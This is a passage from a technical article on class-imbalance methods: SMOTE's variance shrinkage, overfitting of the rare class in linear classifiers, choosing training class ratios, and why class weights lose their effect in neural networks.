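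Chawla and colleagues had a related problem with data from a simulation of a can being crushed, where the positives were points in the crushed part. SMOTE could place synthetic points beneath the can's surface, where they were no longer of interest, so the researchers used less SMOTE on these data than on other datasets.

Hassanat, Tarawneh and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning*, tested whether more than 70 oversampling methods generate synthetic positives that resemble negatives. They hid some of the negatives, generated synthetic positives from the remaining data, and checked whether the new points were most similar to positives or to negatives, including the hidden ones. On three datasets, they found that every method generated positives that were most likely negatives. They advise against oversampling in real applications.

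This test alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Where the classes overlap and positives are rare, the case most similar to a genuine new positive will often also be a negative. A better measure of the harm would be how much more often synthetic positives fail the test than real positives that the generator hasn't seen.

Interpolation can also help if the space between the three calcifications really belongs to the positive class, because synthetic points there lead the tree to draw one larger box around all three. Chawla and colleagues consider this the main advantage over copying, but it comes from an assumption about the shape of the positive class, not from new observations.

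### What SMOTE does to the distribution

Averages vary less than the values that go into them, and a SMOTE point is a weighted average of two positives. Write *X* for the seed's value on one feature, *X*′ for the neighbour's and *u* for the random fraction. If the two values are independent and have the same mean and the same variance σ², the synthetic value keeps that mean, but its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[(1-u)X+uX'\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-u)^2+u^2\big]\,\sigma^2=\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac13\right)\sigma^2=\tfrac23\,\sigma^2$$

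The standard deviation is therefore about 18% too small. Neighbours are never strictly independent, because SMOTE selects points that are close together. If their values have a correlation of ρ, the variance factor becomes (2 + ρ)/3, which approaches 1 as the neighbours become identical. Blagus and Lusa found in simulations that independence is a good approximation with many features but not with few.

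This shrinkage could explain part of the miscalibration described earlier. A logistic regression trained on positives with too little spread will overestimate how well the features separate the classes. If the true class variances are equal, the coefficients might be roughly a fifth too large after full balancing. This is consistent with van den Goorbergh and colleagues' finding that SMOTE makes predictions too extreme.

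Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, proved that each synthetic point converges on its seed as the number of positives grows, if the positives occupy a bounded region and SMOTE keeps choosing among five neighbours. This happens because the five nearest positives get closer. For *K* neighbours, *n* positives and *d* features, the typical distance between a synthetic point and its seed is of the order (*K*/*n*)^(1/*d*). The table gives this quantity for *K* = 5, as a rough share of the size of the region and without constant factors.

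| Features | 100 positives | 1,000 positives | 100,000 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

SMOTE does little more than copy existing examples when there are two features and many positives. With 100 features, the neighbours are far apart even with 100,000 positives, and the loss of variance matters more than the copying.

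Sakho and colleagues also proved that the distribution of SMOTE's synthetic points converges to the true distribution of the positives as *n* grows. However, the synthetic points add hardly any variety to the originals. In a simulation with two features, they compared the distance from synthetic points to the nearest original with the same distance for fresh real points. This relative diversity rose with the number of positives when *K* rose too, but not when *K* stayed at five.

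In random forests whose trees had a fixed depth, SMOTE performed much like copying. It sometimes did better than copying when the researchers tuned the depth, probably because distinct points allow more splits than identical ones. Using cross-validation to choose *K*, the number of nearest neighbours SMOTE considers, didn't consistently improve predictions on real data, even though the theory suggests that five is often too few.

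Sakho and colleagues proved that the density of SMOTE's synthetic points falls to zero at the edge of the positive class, even when real positives are as common there as elsewhere. SMOTE never places a point outside the area that the real positives enclose, and in a round region, a synthetic point can land close to the edge only if one of the two real positives it was made from is at least as close.

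They acknowledge that the proof covers only an extremely thin layer at the default setting. For n positives spread evenly through a three-dimensional ball of radius 1, they bound the synthetic density at a distance ε from the edge by 0.89*n*ε^(1/4). With 1,000 positives, this bound is below the true density only within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the surface. The real thinning may reach further in, but the theorem doesn't show that it matters in practice. Using more neighbours makes the synthetic points more varied but widens the layer.

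### SMOTE with many features

Because synthetic cases vary less than real ones, they lie closer to new cases on average, which affects classifiers that compare distances. The *k*-nearest-neighbours method, for example, labels a new case by a vote among the *k* most similar training cases. If new and real training cases come from the same distribution, the squared distance between them averages 2σ² per feature. The squared distance from a new case to a synthetic one averages only (1 + 2/3)σ², so the typical distance is about 9% shorter.

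With only a few features, chance differences between cases hide this gap. With hundreds of features, these differences average out, and the synthetic positives become the nearest neighbours of almost every case. Blagus and Lusa simulated 80 training cases, 36 of them from the smaller class, with no real difference between the classes. Balancing the set took only eight synthetic cases, but with 300 features the nearest neighbour of any test case was synthetic.

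The same thing happened with real tumours. One of their datasets had 22,283 gene measurements for each of 249 breast tumours, and the task was to recognise the 54 tumours of grade 3, the most abnormal grade. The results for five nearest neighbours, using all the measurements, were:

| Treatment | Grade 3 tumours found | Other tumours flagged | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 5.1% | 0.816 |
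| Moved threshold | 61.1% | 10.3% | 0.816 |
| SMOTE | 96.6% | 77.7% | 0.736 |
| Undersampling | 70.0% | 12.2% | 0.850 |

With SMOTE, the classifier flagged nearly all the grade 3 tumours, but only because it flagged most tumours of any grade. The lower ROC-AUC shows that SMOTE also made the classifier's ranking of tumours worse, so changing the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. When Blagus and Lusa first reduced the data to the 40 most informative genes, SMOTE helped this classifier about as much as undersampling did.

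For most other classifiers, SMOTE had little effect in simulations with 1,000 features. On the gene data, it helped random forests, support vector machines and penalised logistic regression, but less than undersampling did. With only five features, SMOTE made most classifiers less likely to label everything negative.

SMOTE can also mislead researchers choosing features. It makes the positive class look larger and less variable, so *t*-test *p*-values become too small and too many genes appear to differ between the classes. The ranking of the genes hardly changes, so picking the top 40 is still reasonable.

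*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* derives upper bounds on the excess risk of SMOTE and of copying, again for balanced test data. The bounds are alike, except that SMOTE's has an extra term of order *n*₁^(−1/*d*), where *n*₁ is the number of real positives and *d* the number of features. With 1,000 positives, this is about 0.03 for two features and 0.5 for ten. Halving the term with ten features would take about a thousand times as many positives.

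A larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error, so Xia and Klusowski also report simulations in the paper. They drew two classes from bell-shaped distributions, with 10% positives, and trained logistic regression. SMOTE had a larger excess risk than copying in almost all the simulations, and the gap grew with the number of features. They recommend copying unless the data have few features.

That recommendation is better supported for smooth models such as logistic regression than for trees. The SMOTE bound assumes that a small change in the features causes only a small change in the loss, but a tree's prediction can jump at each split. Copying also harms trees most directly. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) derives a guarantee for kernel-based classifiers, which compare cases by a smooth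 measure of similarity. This bound also weakens quickly as features are added.

### Why the rare class overfits without resampling

A classifier with many features can overfit the rare class even on unaltered training data. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) explain this for linear classifiers in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. In their model, each class has a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, and the distributions differ only in their centres. The number of features *d* is comparable to the number of cases *n*.

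With so many features, a flat boundary can often separate the training classes perfectly. A support vector machine (SVM) then finds the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training case. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same boundary if training continues long enough.

Each case gets a score, its distance from the boundary, which counts as positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. Among new cases, the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, and its tail crosses the boundary. Those are the errors. For training cases, Lyu and colleagues proved that the distribution is the same except for a cut-off at the margin κ:

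$$\text{training score}=\max(\kappa,\ \text{score of a comparable new case})$$

The SVM tilts its boundary to fit the random peculiarities of these particular training cases, so every case that would have scored below κ scores exactly κ. It therefore makes no errors in training, and the training scores don't show the errors it will make on new cases.

The cut falls mostly on the positives because there are few of them. The SVM can push training scores only until the average squared push over all cases reaches a limit, which Lyu and colleagues call a shared "overfitting budget". When positives are a small share of the data, pushing every one of them a long way uses little of the budget, so the best margin comes from a boundary close to the positives. New positives don't get the push, so many of them land on the wrong side of the boundary.

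Lyu and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 simulated cases, 4,000 features and 15% positives. More than half of the distribution for positives lay below the cut. Solving their equations for these values puts about 61% of the distribution for positives and about 18% of the one for negatives below the cut, with the positives using about 60% of the budget. The same equations give the error rates in the table below, where the last two rows are for someone who knows the true distributions.

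| Classifier | Positives missed | Negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on its training cases | 0% | 0% |
| SVM on new cases | 25% | 3% |
| SVM with a rebalanced margin, on new cases | 10% | 10% |
| Rule with the fewest errors at 15% positives | 10% | 1% |
| Rule with the fewest errors on balanced data | 4% | 4% |

Overfitting causes only part of the difference in error rates between the classes. Even the best possible rule misses 10% of positives and flags only 1% of negatives, because favouring the common class reduces the total number of errors. Overfitting adds about 15 percentage points to the miss rate and 2 to the false positive rate.

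To see whether the cut-off occurs outside simulations, Lyu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three kinds of real data:

- measurements of 2,000 genes in 953 immune cells, with 20% in the rare class
- 555 photographs of dogs and deer, each described by 512 features from a pretrained image network, with 10% in the rare class
- 6,377 film reviews, each described by 768 features from a pretrained language model, with 2% in the rare class

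In all three, the training scores fitted a normal curve cut off at the margin. The tests on photographs and reviews trained only a final linear layer, so they don't show what happens when a whole network learns from imbalanced data.

*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor, 2025) gives a related explanation, also for linear classifiers with many features. Noise from common-class examples comes to dominate the coefficients that should identify the rare class.

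### What a larger margin can repair

Lyu and colleagues analyse a remedy that requires a larger margin for positives than for negatives. In the simulated example, the best ratio for balanced errors is about 4.4 to 1. This moves the boundary away from the positives and reduces the share of positives missed from 25% to 10%, but it raises the false positive rate from 3% to 10%. At 15% positives, the total error rate rises from 6% to 10%. As with any other decision threshold, the change is worthwhile only if misses are sufficiently worse than false alarms.

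Lyu and colleagues proved that the new margin changes only the boundary's constant term, not its direction, so the remedy is equivalent to moving the threshold after training. In the example, the learned direction is about 44 degrees from the true one. The rebalanced classifier therefore gets 10% of each class wrong when 4% is possible, and no threshold can close this gap.

In their analysis of extreme imbalance, the effect of the margin depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the imbalance. If they are far apart, the ordinary SVM already finds nearly all the positives. If they are very close together, no choice of margin does much better than guessing. Between these extremes, the ordinary SVM misses almost every positive, while a suitable margin makes both error rates very small.

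Copying can't replace this remedy when the data are perfectly separable. A copied positive repeats a requirement that the boundary of the support vector machine (SVM) already meets, so the boundary doesn't move. A SMOTE point on the line between two positives doesn't move it either, because if both positives are beyond the margin, every point between them is too. This could be one reason SMOTE did so little for SVMs in the simulations with 1,000 features. SVMs that tolerate some training errors can still respond to copies, because copies change the total penalty for those errors.

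A larger margin doesn't make the probabilities reliable either. In simulations with 1,000 cases and 500 features, Lyu and colleagues found that predictions became more exaggerated as positives became rarer, even with the best margin. Prior correction wouldn't fix this exaggeration.

### Separating the causes of overfitting

To measure how much overfitting comes from the copying itself, a developer can train the same tree model once with copies and once with equivalent class weights. In the weighted version, the limits on leaf size and pruning should count distinct cases. If that version does better on untouched test data, the copies probably let the other version meet those limits with too few distinct cases. Resampling before splitting off the test data would hide the problem, because the training set would then contain copies of test cases.

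SMOTE can reduce the overfitting that copied examples cause in decision trees, because the tree draws a few large boxes around the positives instead of many small ones. But SMOTE places synthetic examples on lines between real positives, which reduces their spread, and the model can learn these lines or the reduced spread as if they were properties of the class. This risk is lowest when there are few features and the positives form compact groups. Comparing SMOTE with class weights on real test cases can show whether the reduction in one kind of overfitting outweighs the other.

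If the model ranks new positives poorly whether it is trained with class weights, copied examples or SMOTE, the likely cause is too few positives for the number of features. Resampling can't fix this because it adds no real observations. Collecting more positives addresses the problem directly, while using fewer features or stronger regularisation makes the model less able to fit noise.

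## Which training ratio works best for a given field ratio

The class ratio that works best when a developer is collecting a fixed number of examples may not be a good reason to alter a dataset that already exists. If a bank can afford to investigate and label only 1,000 payments, each extra fraud it includes takes the place of a legitimate payment. But if the bank already has 1,000 frauds and 99,000 legitimate payments, discarding a legitimate payment doesn't give it another fraud.

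### Spending a fixed budget of examples

Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, studied the fixed-budget question in the most detail. The question arose with one of their own datasets, where the task was to tell business phone lines from residential ones. The labels were available from the start, but each training example had to summarise hundreds or thousands of call records. They could make about 650,000 examples from some 600 million records, and were free to choose how many came from each class.

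They used 26 datasets with between 3.9% and 49.9% positives. In each, they set aside a quarter of each class for testing, so the test sets kept the natural ratio. They then trained C4.5 trees at 13 class ratios, the natural one and twelve others from 2% to 95% positives. Each training set was three-quarters the size of the dataset's positive class, so they could create any ratio without duplicating examples. They left the trees unpruned and applied prior correction to the leaf probabilities before labelling the leaves. They ran each ratio 30 times and defined the "best range" as the best ratio plus every ratio whose results didn't differ significantly from it.

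| Measure | Natural ratio outside the best range | Balance outside the best range |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 9 of 26 datasets | all of the 12 most skewed datasets |
| ROC-AUC | 12 of 26 datasets | 7 of 26 datasets |

Weiss and Provost conclude that without further information, the natural ratio is a reasonable default for error rate and a balanced ratio for ROC-AUC. However, the natural ratio can give a much higher error rate than another ratio. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 9.9% positives, the error rate was 4.7% when training at the natural ratio and 2.8% with 40% positives. On Connect Four positions with 9.5% positives, the error rate was 10.6% at the natural ratio and 7.7% with 2% positives.

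Training on a low share of positives can also reduce errors simply by making the trees flag fewer cases. In three datasets (abalone, solar flares and contraceptive use), 2% positives gave the lowest error rate, but even those trees made more errors than a program that always answers "negative". The low share probably helped there mainly because the trees flagged fewer cases.

Under prior shift, ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the field ratio, so the training ratio that maximises it doesn't either. The training ratio that gives the lowest error rate can change with the field ratio, which determines how much each kind of error contributes to that rate.

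### The letter A

The most skewed dataset, "letter-a", has 20,000 images of letters, 3.9% of them the letter A. Each training set had just under 600 images.

| Positives in training | Approximate number of A's | Error rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 2.86% | 0.711 |
| 3.9% (natural) | 23 | 2.78% | 0.772 |
| 5% | 29 | 2.75% | 0.799 |
| 10% | 60 | 2.59% | 0.865 |
| 20% | 115 | 3.03% | 0.891 |
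| 30% | 175 | 3.79% | 0.911 |
| 50% | 290 | 5.38% | 0.937 |
| 80% | 470 | 12.37% | 0.954 |
| 95% | 560 | 26.14% | 0.940 |

The error rate is lowest when 10% of the training examples are positive, although ratios from 2% to 10% are all in the best range. Balanced training gives an error rate of 5.38%, which is worse than the 3.9% of a classifier that never predicts "A". ROC-AUC, however, rises from 0.772 at the natural ratio to 0.937 with balanced training and peaks at 80% positives.

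Splitting the errors by class explains both columns. With natural training, the tree missed 41.5% of the A's and mistook 1.2% of the other letters for A's. With balanced training, it missed about 10% and mistook about 5%, going by Weiss and Provost's breakdown. In 10,000 letters, that is about 120 fewer misses and 380 more false alarms, so the balanced tree is better if a miss is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm.

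These results include prior correction. Without it, the error rate of the balanced trees would have been 9.79% instead of 5.38%. Over all 26 datasets, correcting trees trained on balanced data cut the error rate by a relative 10.6% on average, and by 18.2% in the 13 most skewed datasets. It raised the error rate in only one. Weiss and Provost point out that earlier experiments on class ratios omitted this step, which biased their accuracy results towards the natural ratio.

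Even so, the correction probably doesn't remove all the bias. For letter-a, it multiplies the number of negatives in each leaf by about 25, which doesn't change the prediction of a leaf with no negatives. Unpruned trees trained on few negatives can easily have such leaves, which may be why the balanced trees still produced so many false positives.

Weiss and Provost plotted ROC curves from single runs on a related dataset, where the positives were vowels. Balanced training gave the largest area under the curve. Training with 90% positives did much better than training on the natural distribution at high true positive rates. But at low false positive rates, where a detector of something rare has to operate, training on the natural distribution was slightly better than balanced training.

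### What equal training size leaves open

The natural training set for letter-a contained 23 of the roughly 585 A's available. Balancing the classes raised that number to about 290 and only halved the number of other letters. This change cuts the variance of the difference between two class means more than sixfold, so it's no surprise that the ranking improved.

A developer who already has the data doesn't have to make this exchange. The full training pool had about 585 A's and 14,400 other letters. Weiss and Provost never trained on all of it, so their main results can't show whether discarding negatives from it would help.

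Their appendix gives some indication, because they repeated the experiment with smaller training sets. The full training set with 10% positives has the same number of positives as half of it with 20%, a quarter with 40%, or an eighth with 80%. Only the number of negatives differs. Reading the ROC-AUC values along that line gives:

| Dataset | 9 negatives per positive | 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
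| Letter-a | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| Incomes | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.813 |
| Phone lines | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.837 | 0.831 |
| Forest types | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.957 |

For letter-a, the extra negatives hardly affected the ranking. In the three larger datasets, discarding negatives made the ranking worse at every step. The number of negatives affected the error rate much more. Even for letter-a, the error rate rose from 2.6% in the first column to 24.0% in the last. So the large gain in ROC-AUC from a balanced budget seems to come from having more positives, and a developer can't get that gain by discarding negatives.

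Weiss and Provost don't recommend doing so either. When neither acquiring the data nor learning from them is expensive, they prefer methods that use all the data and account for the costs of errors.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared balanced training with training that kept many more negatives, using probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. With 1 to 10 positives, keeping the negatives raised the ROC-AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The extra negatives therefore helped ROC-AUC most when positives were scarcest, which is also when balancing discards the most negatives. On text messages, a kind of spam the probes had not seen in training,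 keeping the negatives slightly lowered recall in both ranges.

### Choosing the ratio while collecting

Trying all 13 ratios before buying the data would defeat the purpose of a budget. For a final training set of *n* examples, it takes about 1.93*n* examples, because the developer needs enough positives for the 95% set and enough negatives for the 2% set. Weiss and Provost designed a procedure that finds a good ratio along the way:

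1. Buy a small first batch, such as 1/32 of the budget, and train on several class ratios made from it.
2. Find the ratio that performs best.
3. Double the size of the training set, buying only what is needed to test ratios near that one.
4. Repeat until the last round, which uses the best ratio from the round before.

Each round tests a range of ratios narrow enough that every example bought can be used in the final training set. For example, if 15% positives did best, the next round tests 10% to 20%. If that round uses half the budget of *n* examples, testing 20% positives takes 0.1*n* positives, and the final set will need at least that many even if 10% turns out to be best.

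They simulated this procedure on seven datasets, once using error rate and once using ROC-AUC. It did better than the default training ratio, which was the natural ratio for error rate and a balanced one for ROC-AUC, in 10 of the 14 comparisons and equally well in the other four. It matched the best of all 13 ratios in 11 of the 14. For letter-a, it reached the highest ROC-AUC, 0.954, but not the lowest error rate.

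The procedure assumes that positive and negative examples cost the same to obtain and that the developer can request either. That is often untrue of fraud, where someone has to verify each reported case, so a confirmed fraud may cost far more to obtain than a legitimate payment. Weiss and Provost say that the procedure can be extended to unequal costs, but they didn't test this.

### A solvable model of anomaly detection

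Experiments with trees can't easily explain why one ratio beats another, because nobody knows the true boundary between the classes. Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, therefore studied an artificial problem in which the boundary is known and the average result of training can be calculated. Each case is a list of *N* features drawn from one bell-shaped distribution. A fixed rule, the "teacher", calls a case **x** an anomaly if

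$$\frac{\mathbf{w}_0\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\sqrt N}+b_0>0$$

The vector **w**₀ gives the direction of a flat boundary, and *b*₀ gives its offset from the centre of the data. A linear classifier, the "student", is trained to recover both from labelled examples.

Pezzicoli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of imbalance:

- Intrinsic imbalance is the share of anomalies that the rule itself produces. It depends only on the offset. With *b*₀ = −0.6 it is 27%, and with *b*₀ = −3 it is about 0.1%.
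- Training imbalance is the share of anomalies in the training set, which the developer can choose.
- Test imbalance is the share of anomalies in the test set. It affects some metrics but not what the student has learned.

Unlike changing the test imbalance, which is an ordinary prior shift, changing the intrinsic imbalance moves the boundary and so changes which cases are anomalies. As the boundary moves outwards, anomalies become rarer and lie closer to it, because the bell curve falls off so quickly beyond it.

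The number of training examples is fixed in this model too, so its results concern how to divide those examples between the classes. Training at the intrinsic ratio was never best for either the direction or the offset of the boundary. If one class dominates the training set, a student that assigns everything to that class makes few training errors. A very large number of boundaries produce this result, so training tends to end at one of them. With a more balanced set, these boundaries produce more training errors.

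Exact balance was generally not optimal either, because of two opposing effects. Anomalies lie close to the boundary, so they are more informative than normal cases, which favours more than 50% positives. If the student is given the offset, the best training set contains only anomalies. But when anomalies are rare, a wide gap separates them from typical normal cases, and many wrong boundaries fit into this gap without causing training errors. Additional negatives help to fill the gap, which favours less than 50% positives.

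Which effect is stronger depends on the amount of data, and the best training ratio doesn't move steadily in one direction as data are added or anomalies become rarer. With 1.1 training cases per feature, balanced accuracy was highest slightly above 50% positives. With 8 cases per feature, the best ratio also depended on the measure of success. The student's boundary was best aligned with the teacher's at about 45% positives, while accuracy on a balanced test set peaked at about 55%.

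The randomness of training also matters. In practice, it increases with the learning rate and decreases with the batch size. Pezzicoli and colleagues found that randomness below a certain level hardly affected performance. Above that level, the student model became more biased towards the larger class in the training data, and a poor choice of ratio harmed performance more.

The tests on real images support the general point better than the exact numbers. On a small dataset of industrial product photographs, with the training size fixed, the best results came with 10% to 30% positives, but the test set had only 100 images. On a larger dataset of everyday objects, with planes as the anomalies, the pattern was similar to what the theory predicts but too weak to be conclusive.

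### When balance is optimal

Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (*Restoring balance*, 2024) solved a similar model and found that balanced training data works best. In their model, the two classes have different centres but the same spread and correlations, which removes the asymmetry that makes anomalies more informative. They trained a linear support vector machine, which penalises every case that isn't at least a margin κ on the correct side of the boundary.

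Their explicit result is for a very large margin, and it is easy to see why balance matters there. Write the score of a case as **w**·**x** − *b*, and suppose there are *P* positives with mean **m**₊ and *N* negatives with mean **m**₋. If the margin is so large that every case incurs a penalty, the total is

$$\kappa(P+N)-\mathbf{w}\cdot(P\,\mathbf{m}_+-N\,\mathbf{m}_-)+b\,(P-N)$$

When *P* = *N*, the last term vanishes and the weights point from one class centre to the other. When negatives are more common, increasing *b* keeps reducing the penalty, so training raises *b* until the classifier labels nearly everything negative. Balanced accuracy then falls to about 50%, the same as random guessing.

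With a smaller margin, balanced accuracy still peaks when the training classes are roughly balanced, but moderate imbalance lowers it less. Loffredo and colleagues found that their theory closely predicted results on standard image datasets when the two classes had similar correlations between features.

In the same model, by contrast, ROC-AUC changed little with the class ratio and was highest away from balance. Loffredo and colleagues see this as a weakness of ROC-AUC, because it doesn't depend on the constant term *b*, which imbalance affects most. But moving the threshold also corrects *b*, so the small change in ROC-AUC suggests that balancing does little beyond that.

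They also compared ways to balance an existing dataset. Discarding negatives until the classes were equal was never the best method. Discarding some negatives and copying positives to make up the rest worked best when the imbalance was severe, and copying positives alone worked best when it was mild. All these training sets were balanced, so the comparison doesn't show whether a dataset should be balanced at all.

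### Partial resampling

Developers can also stop resampling before the classes are equal. Kamalov, Atiya and Elreedy tested this in *Partial Resampling of Imbalanced Data* (2022), using 20 datasets with between 8.6 and 26 negatives per positive. They applied ten resampling methods, including SMOTE, copying positives and random undersampling, to lower the number of negatives per positive to values from 5 to 1. They trained random forests and support vector machines on the resampled data and tested them on data with the natural ratio.

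Balanced accuracy was often highest at 0.7 to 0.8 positives per negative, or 41% to 44% positives. When results were averaged over the ten methods, full balance was best for random forests in only 4 of the 20 datasets. Kamalov and colleagues recommend 0.75 as a default, and searching over several ratios where possible.

The evidence against full balance is weaker than that count suggests. The study compared nine resampled ratios, so if all nine were equally good, full balance would come first by chance in about two datasets out of 20. The differences are also small. For random forests, going from no resampling to full balance raised balanced accuracy from 71.6% to 76.6% on average. Stopping at 0.8 instead added another 0.2 percentage points, and stopping at 0.7 added 0.4.

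The choice of metric made a larger difference. The average of the F1 scores for the two classes was often highest at 0.2 or 0.3 positives per negative, or 17% to 23% positives. This is expected if resampling acts partly as a change of threshold, because F1 for the rare class falls more with extra false alarms than balanced accuracy does, and so favours a classifier that flags fewer cases. Kamalov and colleagues didn't compare resampling with a tuned threshold, and most of the five-point gain might disappear if they did.

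The study found little relation between the best ratio and either the original imbalance or the number of features. Larger datasets tended to do best with less resampling, though there were too few datasets to be confident of this. The six datasets whose best setting was 0.5 or lower had 5,512 cases on average, compared with 2,705 for the rest. The study suggests that a large dataset already contains enough positives to learn from.

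### What to calculate and what to tune

When the field ratio changes under prior shift, a developer can calculate the new precision, the corrected probabilities and the threshold that suits known error costs without further training.

No comparable formula predicts how the training ratio will change the decision rule a model learns. The change depends on the learner, the number of positives and the shape of the classes, as the differences between the two solvable models show. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports that when only a network's last layer was retrained, the best-performing class weights changed with the number of training samples and differed from the usual choice, the ratio between the class shares.

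Developers have to compare training ratios by experiment, using validation data that has the field ratio or is weighted to match it. A balanced validation set can lead to the wrong choice. In the model by Pezzicoli and colleagues, the training ratio with the highest accuracy or F1 changed when they changed the test ratio. Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC don't depend on the test ratio, but they may not measure what matters in the field.

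The threshold needs to be tuned separately for each training ratio. Otherwise, a ratio may perform best only because it suits the default threshold of 0.5. The candidates should include the original data with a tuned threshold. If it performs as well as the others, there is no need to resample.

A very fine search over training ratios is rarely worthwhile. At a base rate of 1%, a validation set of 10,000 cases has about 100 positives, so a measured recall of 80% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Comparing models on the same cases removes some of that uncertainty, but the small differences between models trained with 0.7, 0.8 and 1 positive per negative would still be very hard to detect. Trying a few widely spaced ratios, such as the natural one and 10%, 25% and 50% positives, is enough to find any large effect.

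## Balancing in neural networks

A neural network can often fit every label in its training set, however the developer weights the classes. Class weights can then lose their effect, because no training errors remain to trade off against each other. Networks also learn their own features, the internal measurements from which the last layer computes its scores. Resampling can therefore change these features as well as the boundary between the classes.

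### Why class weights fade

Suppose there are only two training cases, a positive with a feature *x* of 1 and a negative with an *x* of −1. The score is *wx* + *b*, and the positive has a class weight of 99. A case's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero, which is *w* + *b* for the positive and *w* − *b* for the negative. Neural networks usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is close to e^(−margin) once the margin is fairly large. The total loss is therefore about

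$$99\,e^{-(w+b)}+e^{-(w-b)}$$

The weight of 99 has the same effect as reducing the positive's margin by log 99, or 4.6. Training makes up for this by moving *b* to 2.3, which puts the boundary at *x* = −2.3/*w* instead of 0. But both cases are on the correct side, so training can always lower the loss by increasing *w*. This moves the boundary back toward 0, from −0.46 when *w* is 5 to −0.23 when it is 10 and −0.05 when it is 50. The movement is slow because *w* grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Reaching 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5.

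*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that the lasting effect of class weights on a linear classifier depends on whether a flat boundary can separate the classes. If it can, the weights affect how fast training approaches the boundary with the largest margin, but they don't change the final boundary. If the classes overlap, some errors are unavoidable, and the weights permanently shift the boundary. Class weights therefore keep their effect in a typical clinical model, where the classes overlap on a handful of features.

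Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already demonstrated the fading in realistic networks. They trained an image network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs depended on the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, it no longer did. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure is somewhat flattering, because each of the 17 was a majority vote of nine runs.)

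Byrd and Lipton also simulated class imbalance by removing some of the images in one class and weighting the loss to compensate. Removing the images clearly changed the predictions, but the weights failed to balance them. They therefore suggest undersampling as a possible alternative to weighting when the training set is large.

How much class weights affect a neural network depends on how long it is trained. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four passes, when class weights can still have a large effect.

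L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, limits the growth of *w* and so preserves some of the effect of the class weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't preserve it. Byrd and Lipton found it perplexing that the weights' effect should depend on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, also found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect when the training classes were equal in size. With imbalances of up to 16 to 1, though, weights didn't correct the predictions even with the penalty. Vo tried only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have worked.

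Another remedy is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the fading of the weights' effect to the exponential form of cross-entropy. With a loss that falls like 1/margin, the boundary in the two-case example settles at −0.64 however long training lasts. In the paper's linear model, if one class is τ times as common as the other, weighting the rarer class by about τ³ makes the error on balanced test data approach zero as the sample grows. The error of the largest-margin boundary stays at or above 1/8. With 99 negatives per positive, the weight would be nearly a million. In the paper's image tests, the new loss improved accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

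Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help at first. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weights, it could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it learned all of these distinctions by about step 70. Their simplified model learns the common classes earlier by a factor of √*R*, where *R* is the ratio of the class sizes, and weights remove the delay without changing the end point. This explanation applies less directly to a detector with two classes, which has only one such distinction to learn.

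### Features and the final layer

Most networks have many layers that compute features and a final linear layer that turns those features into class scores. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested which of these parts benefits from balancing. One of their datasets, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. They trained a network for 90 passes over the data, froze its features, and trained a new final layer for 10 passes with balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often. They compared this with using balanced sampling throughout training. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on a balanced test set.

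| Training | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, natural ratio | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Whole network, balanced | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Whole network, gradual shift from natural to balanced | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Natural ratio, then whole network retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Natural ratio, then only the final layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

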